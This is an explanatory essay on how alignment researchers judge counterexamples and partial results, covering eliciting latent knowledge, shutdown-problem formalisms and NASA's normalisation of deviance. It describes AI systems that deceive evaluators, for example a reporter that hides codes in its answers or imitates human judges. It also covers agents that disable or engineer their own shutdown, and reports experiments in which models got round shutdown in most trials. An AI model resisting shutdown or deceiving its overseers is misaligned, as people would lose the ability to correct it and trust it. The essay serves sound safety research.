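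Penalizing a reporter whose answers change much more than the world does requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The breaker imagines a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can greatly change the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply too, so the honest reporter would also be penalized.

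The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI, since true answers ought to be more useful than human guesses. A dishonest reporter could get the reward by hiding a code in its phrasing. Entrants who left this loophole open got only an honourable mention. Those who closed it, by limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency, forced the breaker to look for subtler codes, such as messages hidden in answers about the dark side of the moon, which nobody could check against the video. ARC counted such a code as a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

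The judges were surprised by the number and quality of the entries. They had also underestimated how similar the entries would be, and most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. ARC may have found most of the obvious ideas, or everyone may have read the same report and started from its list, in which case the 197 proposals represented far fewer independent attempts. The judges admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

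### From a story to a theorem

In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped to be much closer to a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to understand what makes the problem so difficult. Christiano estimated about a 25 per cent chance that progress within a year would change their whole picture. After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to more basic mathematics and described *Formalizing the presumption of independence* as central to its approach. The presumption means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In May 2025, David Matolcsi wrote an essay, listed in the online index *Eliciting latent knowledge*, on how the difficulty of estimating low probabilities hinders ARC's work.

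Researchers still had no worst-case solution in June 2026. That month, Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized the human simulator problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which is the AI's own best guess. The two are the same when the AI is capable enough and has enough information, so rewarding correct answers looks like a good way to train for honesty.

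Problems can arise when the AI faces questions that its evaluator cannot judge. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training set. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and an AI that reports what the engineer would say get the same reward on every training example. If the training method rewards only answers and does not favor either of two AIs that do equally well, it may produce either. The two AIs give different answers when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the evaluator is perfect in training but fallible somewhere else. If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training, and an AI can learn their pattern, every AI that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator.

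The result about perfect evaluators shows that training may go wrong, but not how often. Real training methods tend to produce some equally good solutions more than others, although nobody can predict well which ones. The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the AI, which ARC had recommended to contestants in 2022 because it suspected that better data would never be enough. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same concepts, so they set aside the ontology mismatch that broke imitative generalization.

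In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), the builder proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which kind it faces, and then, once it is deployed, asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. A breaker would ask whether the model works out what an ideal evaluator would accept or keeps imitating the best evaluator it met in training.

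### Should a critic have to demonstrate the flaw?

People who look for flaws in software, by contrast, often have to demonstrate them. Companies that pay outsiders to report security bugs commonly ask for a proof of concept, a short program or list of steps that triggers the bug. A company may receive many reports from people who have misread the code, and running a demonstration is quicker than arguing with each of them. A demonstration also shows that the bug matters in the real program, with all its other protections in place. Machine learning researchers have likewise used working attacks to break many published defences.

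Under a rule that requires a demonstration, ARC's breaker would have had nothing to report in 2021, because nobody had an AI that could rob the SmartVault. Suppose a developer had tested a reporter on 5,000 thefts planned by a weak AI, and it had caught them all. A human simulator would have caught them too, because people could detect every theft. A demonstration needs a theft that people cannot detect, and if a stronger AI carried one out, the people watching would not recognize it as a demonstration. Requiring a demonstration can therefore lead people to accept a method whose flaw appears only in stronger systems.

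Researchers can get around part of this by setting up a test case in which they know the truth but the AI's output does not reveal it. For the 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a team at the research group EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Using probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's internal activity, the team could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

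The worst-case standard would reject these probes, because a breaker only has to imagine a stronger model that stores its knowledge in a form no simple formula can read. Yet the probes usually worked, and a developer who discarded them because of that imagined case might lose something useful. The same is true of ARC's first idea, which was to train a model on easy questions and hope it answered hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that this could fail, not that it would fail in practice.

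One objection to Christiano's stories is that real neural networks do not learn anything as neat as the models in them. He replies that if a method fails for simple kinds of reasoning, he doubts it will work for complicated ones, since he knows of no method that works because the reasoning is complicated. This is a reasonable guess, but a training method could work because of some messy property of real networks that the simple stories leave out.

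Even security specialists do not always wait for a demonstration. SHA-1 is a formula that reduces any file to a short fingerprint, and it is useful for signing documents only if nobody can make two files with the same fingerprint. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find such a pair much faster than by trial and error, though the calculation was too big for them to run. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST told government departments to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. A team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI did not produce the first pair until 2017. NIST was right not to wait, but it had an advantage over ARC's breaker. Cryptographers could calculate how much work the attack would take, whereas nobody can calculate the chance that a reporter will turn out to be a human simulator.

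### Who has to be able to see it?

The flaw in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years, but once Heawood had drawn his map, any careful reader could check it. A good way to test whether a flaw is visible is to ask whether someone other than the critic can follow the case from beginning to end and confirm that the method claims to cover it. The person who proposed the method doesn't have to agree. If their agreement were required, a stubborn proposer could prevent any idea from being rejected.

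ARC's counterexamples pass part of this test easily. An outsider can confirm that a human simulator and a direct translator would give the same answers in training. Confirming that a case is plausible is much harder, and in the contest ARC's own researchers judged this. To avoid fooling themselves, they required that a breaker always be able to make a vague case more precise on request. If the attempt fails, they treat the counterexample as suspect. Outsiders would find a proof or an experiment easier to check than a counterexample. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that, across the field, work people can check with experiments or formal methods is easier to evaluate than conceptual work.

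Whether a critic needs an experiment depends on how much the builder claims. If the builder claims that a reporter will be honest however the predictor works inside, one coherent counterexample refutes the claim, even if it is hypothetical. If the builder claims only that a probe finds the right answers in today's language models, a hypothetical case about a future vault doesn't refute the claim, and the critic should run the probe on one of those models and show where it goes wrong. A developer who later wants to rely on the same probe in a much stronger system is making a broader claim, and has to address the hypothetical case even though nobody can run the experiment yet.

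## When does a partial result count as progress?

A counterexample shows that a method does not do what someone claimed. Researchers have to judge separately whether the work behind the method was worth doing, because nearly everything they have produced on alignment is partial. The shutdown problem is a good test case because it can be stated in a few lines and people have been publishing partial answers to it for more than ten years.

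### An agent that neglects its off-switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The paper studies the crudest kind of correction, a button that shuts the system down. Its agent has a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score, and chooses the action with the highest expected score.

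Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 5 points. If it loses 1 point by disabling the button, it is certain to score 9. The agent will therefore disable the button to maximize its expected score, even if it has no fear of death.

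The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down too. If it also gets 10 points for that, it expects 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it, so it leaves the button alone. But the reward has to be about right. If shutting down earned 20 points, the agent would expect 15 from leaving the button alone and 19 from giving up a point to make sure someone presses it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might do something harmful so that its programmers would press it.

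A fixed payment also goes out of date. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose by shutting down. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference, in which the payment adjusts itself. If nobody presses the button, the agent's score comes from its normal utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>. If somebody does, the score comes from *U*<sub>S</sub>, a function that rewards shutting down, plus a correction term that depends on the agent's earlier action *a*:

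*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*]

E is the expected value. The first part adds the score the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same score with or without a press, whatever it does. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any task value, however little, just to change the chance of a press.

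Now suppose that keeping the button in working order lowers the agent's score by 1 point. The correction makes the agent choose its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, so it expects 9 points if it maintains the button and 10 if it doesn't. It therefore lets the button fail.

A bigger penalty for failing to shut down would not help. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the agent loses 1 point by writing software that stops the machines when someone presses the button, and *U*<sub>S</sub> subtracts a million points if the machines keep moving.

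| | Software that stops the machines | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Task score if nobody presses | 9 | 10 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 9 | 1,000,010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9 | 10 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent writes the software that ignores the button. This happens because the minus sign gives the agent more compensation the worse a shutdown would go. The wiki article *utility indifference* describes a similar version of the technique as flawed for this sort of reason and offers a rule of thumb: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

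The correction can also give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the agent will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values each action by what happens if the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore expects 10 points from building the arm, so it builds it. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". In a more dangerous setting, the agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down if it loses.

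### A fault announced in the abstract

Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that would:

1. make the agent shut down when someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent a press;
3. give it no reason to cause a press;
4. lead it to build only successors and helpers that also obey the button;
5. otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

The corrected function makes the agent shut down and, with some oddities, pursue its normal goal. It fails completely on successors and helpers, and managing the news gives the agent reasons to cause some presses of the shutdown button and prevent others. Soares and colleagues reported these results themselves. They called the problem "wide-open" in their abstract and said before presenting the mathematics that their attempts would "fail in enlightening ways".

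Soares and colleagues therefore published an incomplete solution. The same formula would be a flawed solution if a company installed it and announced that its AI was safe to switch off. They said they were not studying the problem in order to fit shutdown buttons to real agents. Their standard for building an AI was much stricter than their standard for publishing, and they thought that failing to make an agent corrigible was reason enough to abandon a whole project.

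The paper also helps later researchers by identifying which faults look fixable. The agent might stop managing the news if it reasoned about what its actions cause rather than what they are evidence for. Soares and colleagues thought the neglected button would be harder to fix, since the compensation that causes the neglect is central to the technique. They also noticed that two of their requirements conflict, and nobody had said how much effort an agent should put into protecting its button. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly will put in none, while one that protects its button above all else may spend all its time checking that it still works.

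### Designs that nobody should build

*Ad-hoc hack (alignment theory)*, a page on the wiki Arbital, uses the term "ad-hoc hack" for an awkward special-case patch to a part of an AI that ought to have a simple structure, such as a Tuesday-only exception in a utility function. The page advises against using hacks in any advanced AI because they are likely to break something else. It still recommends looking for them, because a hack that produces the right behaviour proves that the behaviour is possible.

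Parametric polymorphism, Benya Fallenstein's proposal for tiling agents, is one example of a partial result that counted as progress. These agents could otherwise fully trust only successors with weaker axioms. Roughly, Fallenstein's agents leave the level of trust as an unspecified number, so that parent and child can follow the same rule. According to Arbital, nobody should build a real AI this way, but the proposal showed which properties a tiling agent can definitely have at the same time and later helped suggest less awkward designs.

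Utility indifference is useful in the same way. Its formula shows that an agent can obey a shutdown button, spend no resources to influence whether it is pressed, and still work normally until then. Before 2015, somebody might reasonably have doubted that this was possible. The result is small, but it resolves that doubt even though the design is unusable. A hack that only seems to behave well in a few examples settles much less, which is why Arbital advises readers to be suspicious of such hacks and look for side effects.

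### Harms removes the competing goal

If an agent's other goals cause the problem, a designer could try leaving them out. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed this in 2024. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) argue for AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would do its tasks only because those people wanted them done, so it would never have to weigh a task against the shutdown button.

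Harms also wrote a formula for how much power a person has, which the AI would try to maximize. In November 2025 he announced that an AI following it would have reason to ruin the world.

His formula takes the score from one imaginary situation and subtracts the score from another. Suppose an AI waiter serves a guest who is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the waiter knows which. The score depends on a second taste, drawn at random. Serving the drink that matches this second taste earns 10, the other drink earns 0, and poison earns −100. In the first situation, the guest orders the drink that matches the second taste, whatever they privately want. The the score to be subtracted comes from a situation where the guest orders what they really want.

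An obedient waiter brings whatever the guest orders. It scores 10 in the positive situation and averages 5 in the negative one, and the formula subtracts the second number from the first, for a total of 5. A murderous waiter serves poison if the order matches what the guest wants and obeys if it doesn't. It averages −45 in the positive situation and −100 in the negative one, so its total is 55, far higher than the obedient waiter's. Real guests nearly always order what they want, so the murderous waiter would poison nearly all of them.

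The error comes from another minus sign in front of somebody's values. Harms had warned readers not to trust his mathematics, but hardly anyone checked the formula, and no reader seems to have noticed the error. He found it himself while working on a toy problem. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin in October 2025, when the formula had been public for over a year, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal.

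Harms added warnings to his original posts and discarded the formula, except as a cautionary tale. He considered deleting only the formula's negative part, but worried that the AI would then gather power for itself whenever its instructions were unclear. He also became less hopeful about correcting a slightly faulty agent step by step, because a small change to a neural network may greatly change its corrigibility, and developers without a good theory may remove the signs of a fault without fixing it. He still thinks corrigibility is the best single target, but his proposal is incomplete because it no longer has a formal definition of corrigibility.

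### Other ways out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley removes a different part of the problem. Thornley (2024) treats the problem as engineering more than philosophy. He has since proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well whether its life is short or long, but it never prefers one length to the other, so it has no reason to give anything up for more time.

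Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins in a grid while staying neutral about how long the game lasted. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the agents did nearly as well as possible for whatever length of game they got, but objects to how much they give up by being neutral. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

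Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can rewrite its own rewards and some catastrophes earn points. He instead gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. He sets the weights so far apart that the task can never outweigh safety. This works only because he caps the reward for the task; without a cap, a large enough reward would outweigh safety. With these weights, the agent should give up the 1 point to maintain its button.

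For a single decision, Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in learning the goals and planning for them. His result for a series of decisions, which also covers successors, is much weaker than it sounds because it requires every safety margin to exceed a threshold. That threshold depends on all the weights and on the discount factor γ, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than that goal's own weight, while the four safety weights add up to more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9.

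An agent like that hardly looks ahead. Raising the weights doesn't help, because the threshold rises with them. The bound also multiplies the errors by a factor that passes 400 million within ten rounds. In reply to a reader's worry about ranked goals, Nayebi has pointed out that the safety goals are checks on the agent's next step and need little foresight. Someone may therefore be able to prove a better theorem, but his published one covers very little.

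*Corrigibility Transformation* (October 2025) makes a more modest claim. It describes a way to convert any goal into a corrigible version, and claims to meet every requirement on the 2015 list except the one about successors, for which it offers an extension. Researchers still use the list, though they have moved on from the formula. Nayebi and *Corrigibility Transformation* both evaluate their proposals against it, and Thornley and Thorstad start from shorter versions.

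### Does the work touch the hard part?

Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, proposed a stricter test in a 2022 post. He asked whether each of several research plans would solve the hard part of alignment if it succeeded on its own terms. Soares thinks the hard part is what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new areas but its alignment does not. He compares this with humans, who evolved to have children and then invented birth control.

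Most plans failed the test. Soares objected that training an AI to be truthful assumes somebody can keep a very capable AI pursuing truth, when nobody knows how to keep one pursuing any chosen goal, even making diamonds. He thought that ARC's reporter would lose its ability to interpret the AI just when the AI became dangerous. He supported research into the inner workings of AI models, but expected it to play a smaller part. He doubted that John Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would share would work, but it still passed, since the test is only about where a plan is aimed.

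Soares was careful not to conclude too much from a failure. He admitted that he was arguing with imaginary versions of his colleagues, praised everyone he discussed, and wrote that there was "dignity in attacking a variety of other real problems".

Several of the plans Soares rejected had never claimed to do what he wanted. One was an appendix on truthful AI, whose main author replied that it was never meant as a plan for the central problems. Another was ELK, and one of the people working on it replied that it was meant as an ingredient for a different part of alignment. Soares cared most about what he saw as the hard part, getting a goal into a powerful AI and keeping it there, and he complained that these incomplete solutions left it out. The 2015 paper leaves it out too, since it looks for the right utility function and assumes that programmers can install it.

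A test like this is only as good as the judgement about what is hard, and Soares's colleagues didn't share his. Rohin Shah thought the sharp left turn was unlikely, and Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent. Paul Christiano answered that researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and make progress on those, accepting that others will turn up later. He considered a difficulty concrete if someone can give examples of it and show how it makes particular approaches fail, as a breaker does in ARC's game, even if it isn't stated mathematically. He said he would take the sharp left turn more seriously if it had emerged from a series of such failures.

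One critic objected that describing the problem concretely may be the hard part, in which case people who follow Christiano's advice will work on everything else. This can happen, but the advice has an advantage over Soares's test because researchers can find out that they were wrong about a concrete difficulty by working on it, whereas they may not find out that they were wrong about the sharp left turn until it happens.

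People also disagree about how hard the shutdown problem is. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that it is hard in the cases that matter, where an AI is about to cause a catastrophe and people urgently ask it to stop. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that the three models it tested stopped resisting when the team explained how to comply.

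These results are weak evidence for or against catastrophe, since the task was harmless and the models date from 2025. But they affect how valuable a partial solution is. If a clear request is usually enough to make an agent accept shutdown, Thornley's agents give up a lot of usefulness to prevent something rare, though that loss may be worth accepting if more capable agents learn to resist.

### Mistakes in the right direction

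Adam Shimi, who wrote *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, would count much more as progress than Soares would. His title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura's description of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later used the conjecture named after the two men to prove Fermat's last theorem. Shimi advises readers to ask what a weak idea could lead to. He disagreed with ARC's constraints on ELK, its statement of the problem and every proposed solution, but he valued the work because it made people either solve the problem or explain why they couldn't.

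Several readers replied that the historical examples favor this argument because people remember the bad ideas that led to something useful and forget the far greater number that didn't. One pointed out that a mistake in mathematics is productive if it is useful for anything, whereas people working on alignment need ideas that help with one particular problem. Shimi himself thought they might have only 5 to 15 years to solve it.

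Researchers also have trouble telling at the time which direction is right. Kempe's chains were productive, but for eleven years mathematicians valued his paper for the theorem it failed to prove. A fairer test is whether other people can use part of a flawed result without trusting the rest. Work on utility indifference produced a list of requirements and a warning about minus signs. People may not apply such lessons, though. Harms repeated the error even though the warning was available to him.

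Shimi's best example is computational complexity theory, the study of how much work a computer needs to solve a problem. Its most famous open question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Hardly any specialists work on it directly, and much of what they have learned is about why it is so hard to answer. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that if all computers had access to an "oracle" that instantly answers certain questions, P would equal NP with some oracles and not with others. Many standard methods of proof would work equally well whichever oracle the computers had, so none of those methods can settle the question. Researchers were no closer to an answer, but they could stop trying those methods.

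A few results on the shutdown problem count as progress because they rule out designs that people might otherwise keep pursuing. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that an agent cannot robustly and coherently combine a weak form of indifference to shutdown with a sensible-looking rule for choosing between actions that leave the chance of shutdown equal. A designer who wants both can stop looking for a way to combine them and decide which to relax. Nayebi's proof about single rewards should save people time in the same way.

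A negative result applies only where its assumptions hold, and it is harder to agree on assumptions about AI than about computation. Krakovna and Kramár showed that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations, if training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit the training examples. Thorstad answers that real models don't learn this way. If they did, a model that had learned not to steal a garden snake could be as likely as not to steal an albino one. The theorem may therefore be correct but rule out very little. Complexity theorists also have more time, because nobody is about to deploy a system that depends on whether P equals NP.

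### Useful but not sufficient

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research defends work on methods that he expects to fail for the most powerful AI systems. Developers may only need to align systems slightly more capable than people, which could then help with the rest of the work. A method might also work on stronger systems by luck, become part of a better method, or teach a team how to do the research. But he also takes seriously the possibility that this work will be wasted, as much early work on computer vision now seems to have been, since neural networks replaced it. A good theory of alignment might likewise replace today's methods.

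Shlegeris worries that researchers say a method is useful, which may be true, and then talk as though it were enough. The method may pass every test on weak systems, and the flaws that people can already foresee with stronger systems may not show up in experiments before those systems exist. He admits that many of these researchers aren't careless but disagree with him about the flaws. Even so, they could say which systems they expect the method to work for, so that readers can judge that claim.

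It is easy to make this mistake even after proving a theorem. Nayebi describes what remains after his proofs as "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". But his formula for truthfulness, one of his five goals, scores the AI's statements against the true state of the world, which he assumes is hidden from both the AI and the person supervising it. In practice, a developer would have to train a system to produce that score, using examples labelled by people who can be fooled. ARC's human simulator would do very well in that training. Nayebi has shown what a developer could do with a reliable measure of honesty, but the developer would still have to find one.

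## Why do standards fall when a problem stays hard?

Nobody has found the measure of honesty that Nayebi's design needs. When a piece like that stays missing for years, people may stop asking for it. This can happen to a single researcher, to a field when the people who kept asking leave, and to an organisation when it gets used to a fault. The best evidence is about organisations and comes from spaceflight rather than AI.

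### Dropping a requirement that looks impossible

Yudkowsky's essay *On Doing the Impossible* distinguishes two meanings of "impossible." The first is a mathematical proof that something cannot be done, given certain axioms. The second is "I can't see any way to do that." He admits he had only ever used the word in the second, weaker sense.

As a young man, Yudkowsky decided that understanding intelligence precisely was impossible, so he stopped trying and imagined solving the problem through sheer scale. When a businessman asked him in 1998 whether a team of reasonable size could build the AI he had described, Yudkowsky replied that it would take thirty years and another Manhattan Project. He ignored Friendly AI because he thought it meant deceiving a superintelligence about what was right, which was plainly hopeless. Dropping these requirements made his plans look more achievable, but an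 AI built without them would have been just as dangerous.

He later found that a problem often looked much easier after a year or two of work. People who trust their first impression never do that work, so the problem keeps looking impossible to them. This account relies on one man's memory of his own career, and nobody has built a provably Friendly AI since, so he may have become less intimidated without getting much closer to an answer. He also thought most people should stick to the possible most of the time.

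His distinction is still useful. Nayebi proved his impossibility result about single reward functions, but nobody has proved that training can't produce an honest reporter for ARC's vault. Someone who drops that requirement is relying on past failures to meet it.

John Wentworth thinks a researcher can drop a requirement in a few seconds. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he imagines a newcomer, Carol, who is studying how to elicit latent knowledge. She notices that a thief who tampers with the sensors also destroys the feedback she would need to train an honest reporter. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate feedback, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She justifies this only afterwards, perhaps by adding a simplifying assumption and saying that the problem is impossible without it, or by explaining that her work is meant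 for near-term AIs, which will then solve the harder part.

A careful researcher might give the same reasons. Shlegeris, for example, defends aligning slightly superhuman systems that could help with the rest, and he is frank about what might go wrong. Wentworth expects that anyone he argues out of one reason will find another, which makes his diagnosis very hard to refute. He mentions a workshop where people had to solve levels of a puzzle game in advance and reportedly kept inventing simplifying assumptions, but he gives no figures. He also apologises to his colleagues for speculating about their thinking.

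If Carol states her assumption and claims no more than it allows, her result is an incomplete solution, and she hasn't lowered any standard. The standard falls if she or her readers later forget the assumption and talk as though she had solved the original problem.

### Who stays in the field

Wentworth thinks selection does more harm than flinching. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AIs and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress, and his funders can see the results, so he carries on. Wentworth doubts that Bob's work will help humanity survive, but whether it will is much harder to measure than whether Bob has produced something.

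A field can shift quickly towards easy problems without anyone changing their mind about what matters. Suppose 100 people start out, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 60 per cent of those on hard problems give up or lose their funding, compared with 20 per cent of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people are left on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones, so nearly nine in ten of those remaining work on easy problems. Next year's newcomers will learn the subject mostly from them. Yudkowsky describes a similar filter when he complains that researchers lose status by saying "I'm not ready".

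Companies can select ideas as well as people. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is too difficult for racing to be acceptable. Another has a theory that, read generously, sometimes permits it. The executive adopts the second theory, and the version that spreads through the company supports racing more than the adviser intended.

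The people in Wentworth's examples are all invented, and he assumes that most of the field works on the wrong things. Researchers could test part of his argument by using grant records to see whether people who start on hard problems leave sooner, but the records wouldn't show whether the abandoned problems were the important ones. ARC is a partial counterexample, because after its prize contest it turned to more basic mathematics instead of something easier. Wentworth also allows that the easy problems may be the right ones, and Alice was right to leave if eliciting latent knowledge is hopeless.

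He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past the doctorate and give them a community mostly separate from the present one. He says such people tend to see ways to approach the hard problems. This would help only if they made progress that others could recognise, since funders would still reward the progress they could see.

### How NASA got used to burned seals

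The space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, with a second ring at each joint in case the first failed. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the presidential commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

The first bad sign came in 1977, when engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The joint should have closed, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the movement would matter. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup, although NASA wrote in the same document that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure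 passed about 40 per cent of its maximum.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the main O-rings. Nobody reported this to the top-level review before the next flight. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second O-ring was not a dependable backup and changed the joint's classification, but the shuttle kept flying. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and Thiokol had raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable each time they found new damage.

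In January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger below 53°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at launch was 36°F. The seals failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he examined officials' claim that the seal had "a safety factor of three." They reasoned that the gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius on an earlier flight, while a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep.

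Feynman compared the shuttle's O-ring seals to a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, in case of heavier traffic or weak steel. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings weren't supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant the engineers had misunderstood something, and they couldn't know that the next burn would also stop a third of the way through. NASA predicted the damage with a formula made by fitting a curve to scattered data, but some of the measurements were twice what the formula predicted.

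The burned ring was a visible flaw in the sense used above. The burning occurred under conditions the design was supposed to cover, and anyone who took the booster apart could see it. NASA accepted the burning and still claimed the joint was safe.

Estimates of the risk also drifted away from the evidence. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines' chance of failure, which the manufacturer's engineers put at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer at 1 or 2 in 100.

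Earlier successes gave almost no help in deciding whether the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight or 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch and had always come back. The chance of 24 safe returns was about 79 per cent at the higher risk and nearly 100 per cent at the lower one. The burned O-rings were much better evidence, because a system that fails once in 100,000 flights should not come close to failing so often. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68.

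### Following the rules into an accident

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because it looked like a case of misconduct, and she wanted an example of an organisation that violated its own rules. The commission had described managers who, under pressure to launch on time, broke rules and kept objections from their superiors. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that in the thirteenth month of her research she compared the three most controversial apparent violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the officials had followed the rules every time.

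Some of the confusion came from the word "waiver", NASA's term for a formal procedure for accepting a part that fell short of a requirement. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article on her work by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, says that commission members took the word to mean that managers had recklessly dismissed requirements.

Vaughan traced the history of the boosters from 1977 and found a cycle. Engineers formally recorded a sign of danger, studied the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Each step was small and backed by an analysis, so a joint that would have alarmed everyone in 1977 had become routine by 1985. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

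Vaughan and Feynman seem to disagree about how reckless this was. Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Vaughan replied that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and later flights had convinced people it was safe to fly. Both can be right, because Feynman was judging the argument and Vaughan was judging the people who believed it. The commission was harder on the managers, finding that NASA had played down the joint's problems in briefings. Its chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* says that the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the seals and would probably have stopped it if they had.

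If Vaughan is right, NASA could have replaced every manager and still had the same accident. A similar accident killed seven more people in 2003. Insulating foam had been falling off the fuel tank and damaging the shuttle for years, and this time a piece broke Columbia's wing. Vaughan quotes the shuttle programme's manager saying "We were comfortable with it" a few days later, while holding up a piece of foam.

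Writers on AI have started to borrow her idea. Navaie warns that polite reviewing lets researchers dismiss anomalies as long as nothing visibly breaks. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to companies that let AI agents act with little supervision. An attacker can trick these agents, but companies come to trust them because no attack has done serious damage yet.

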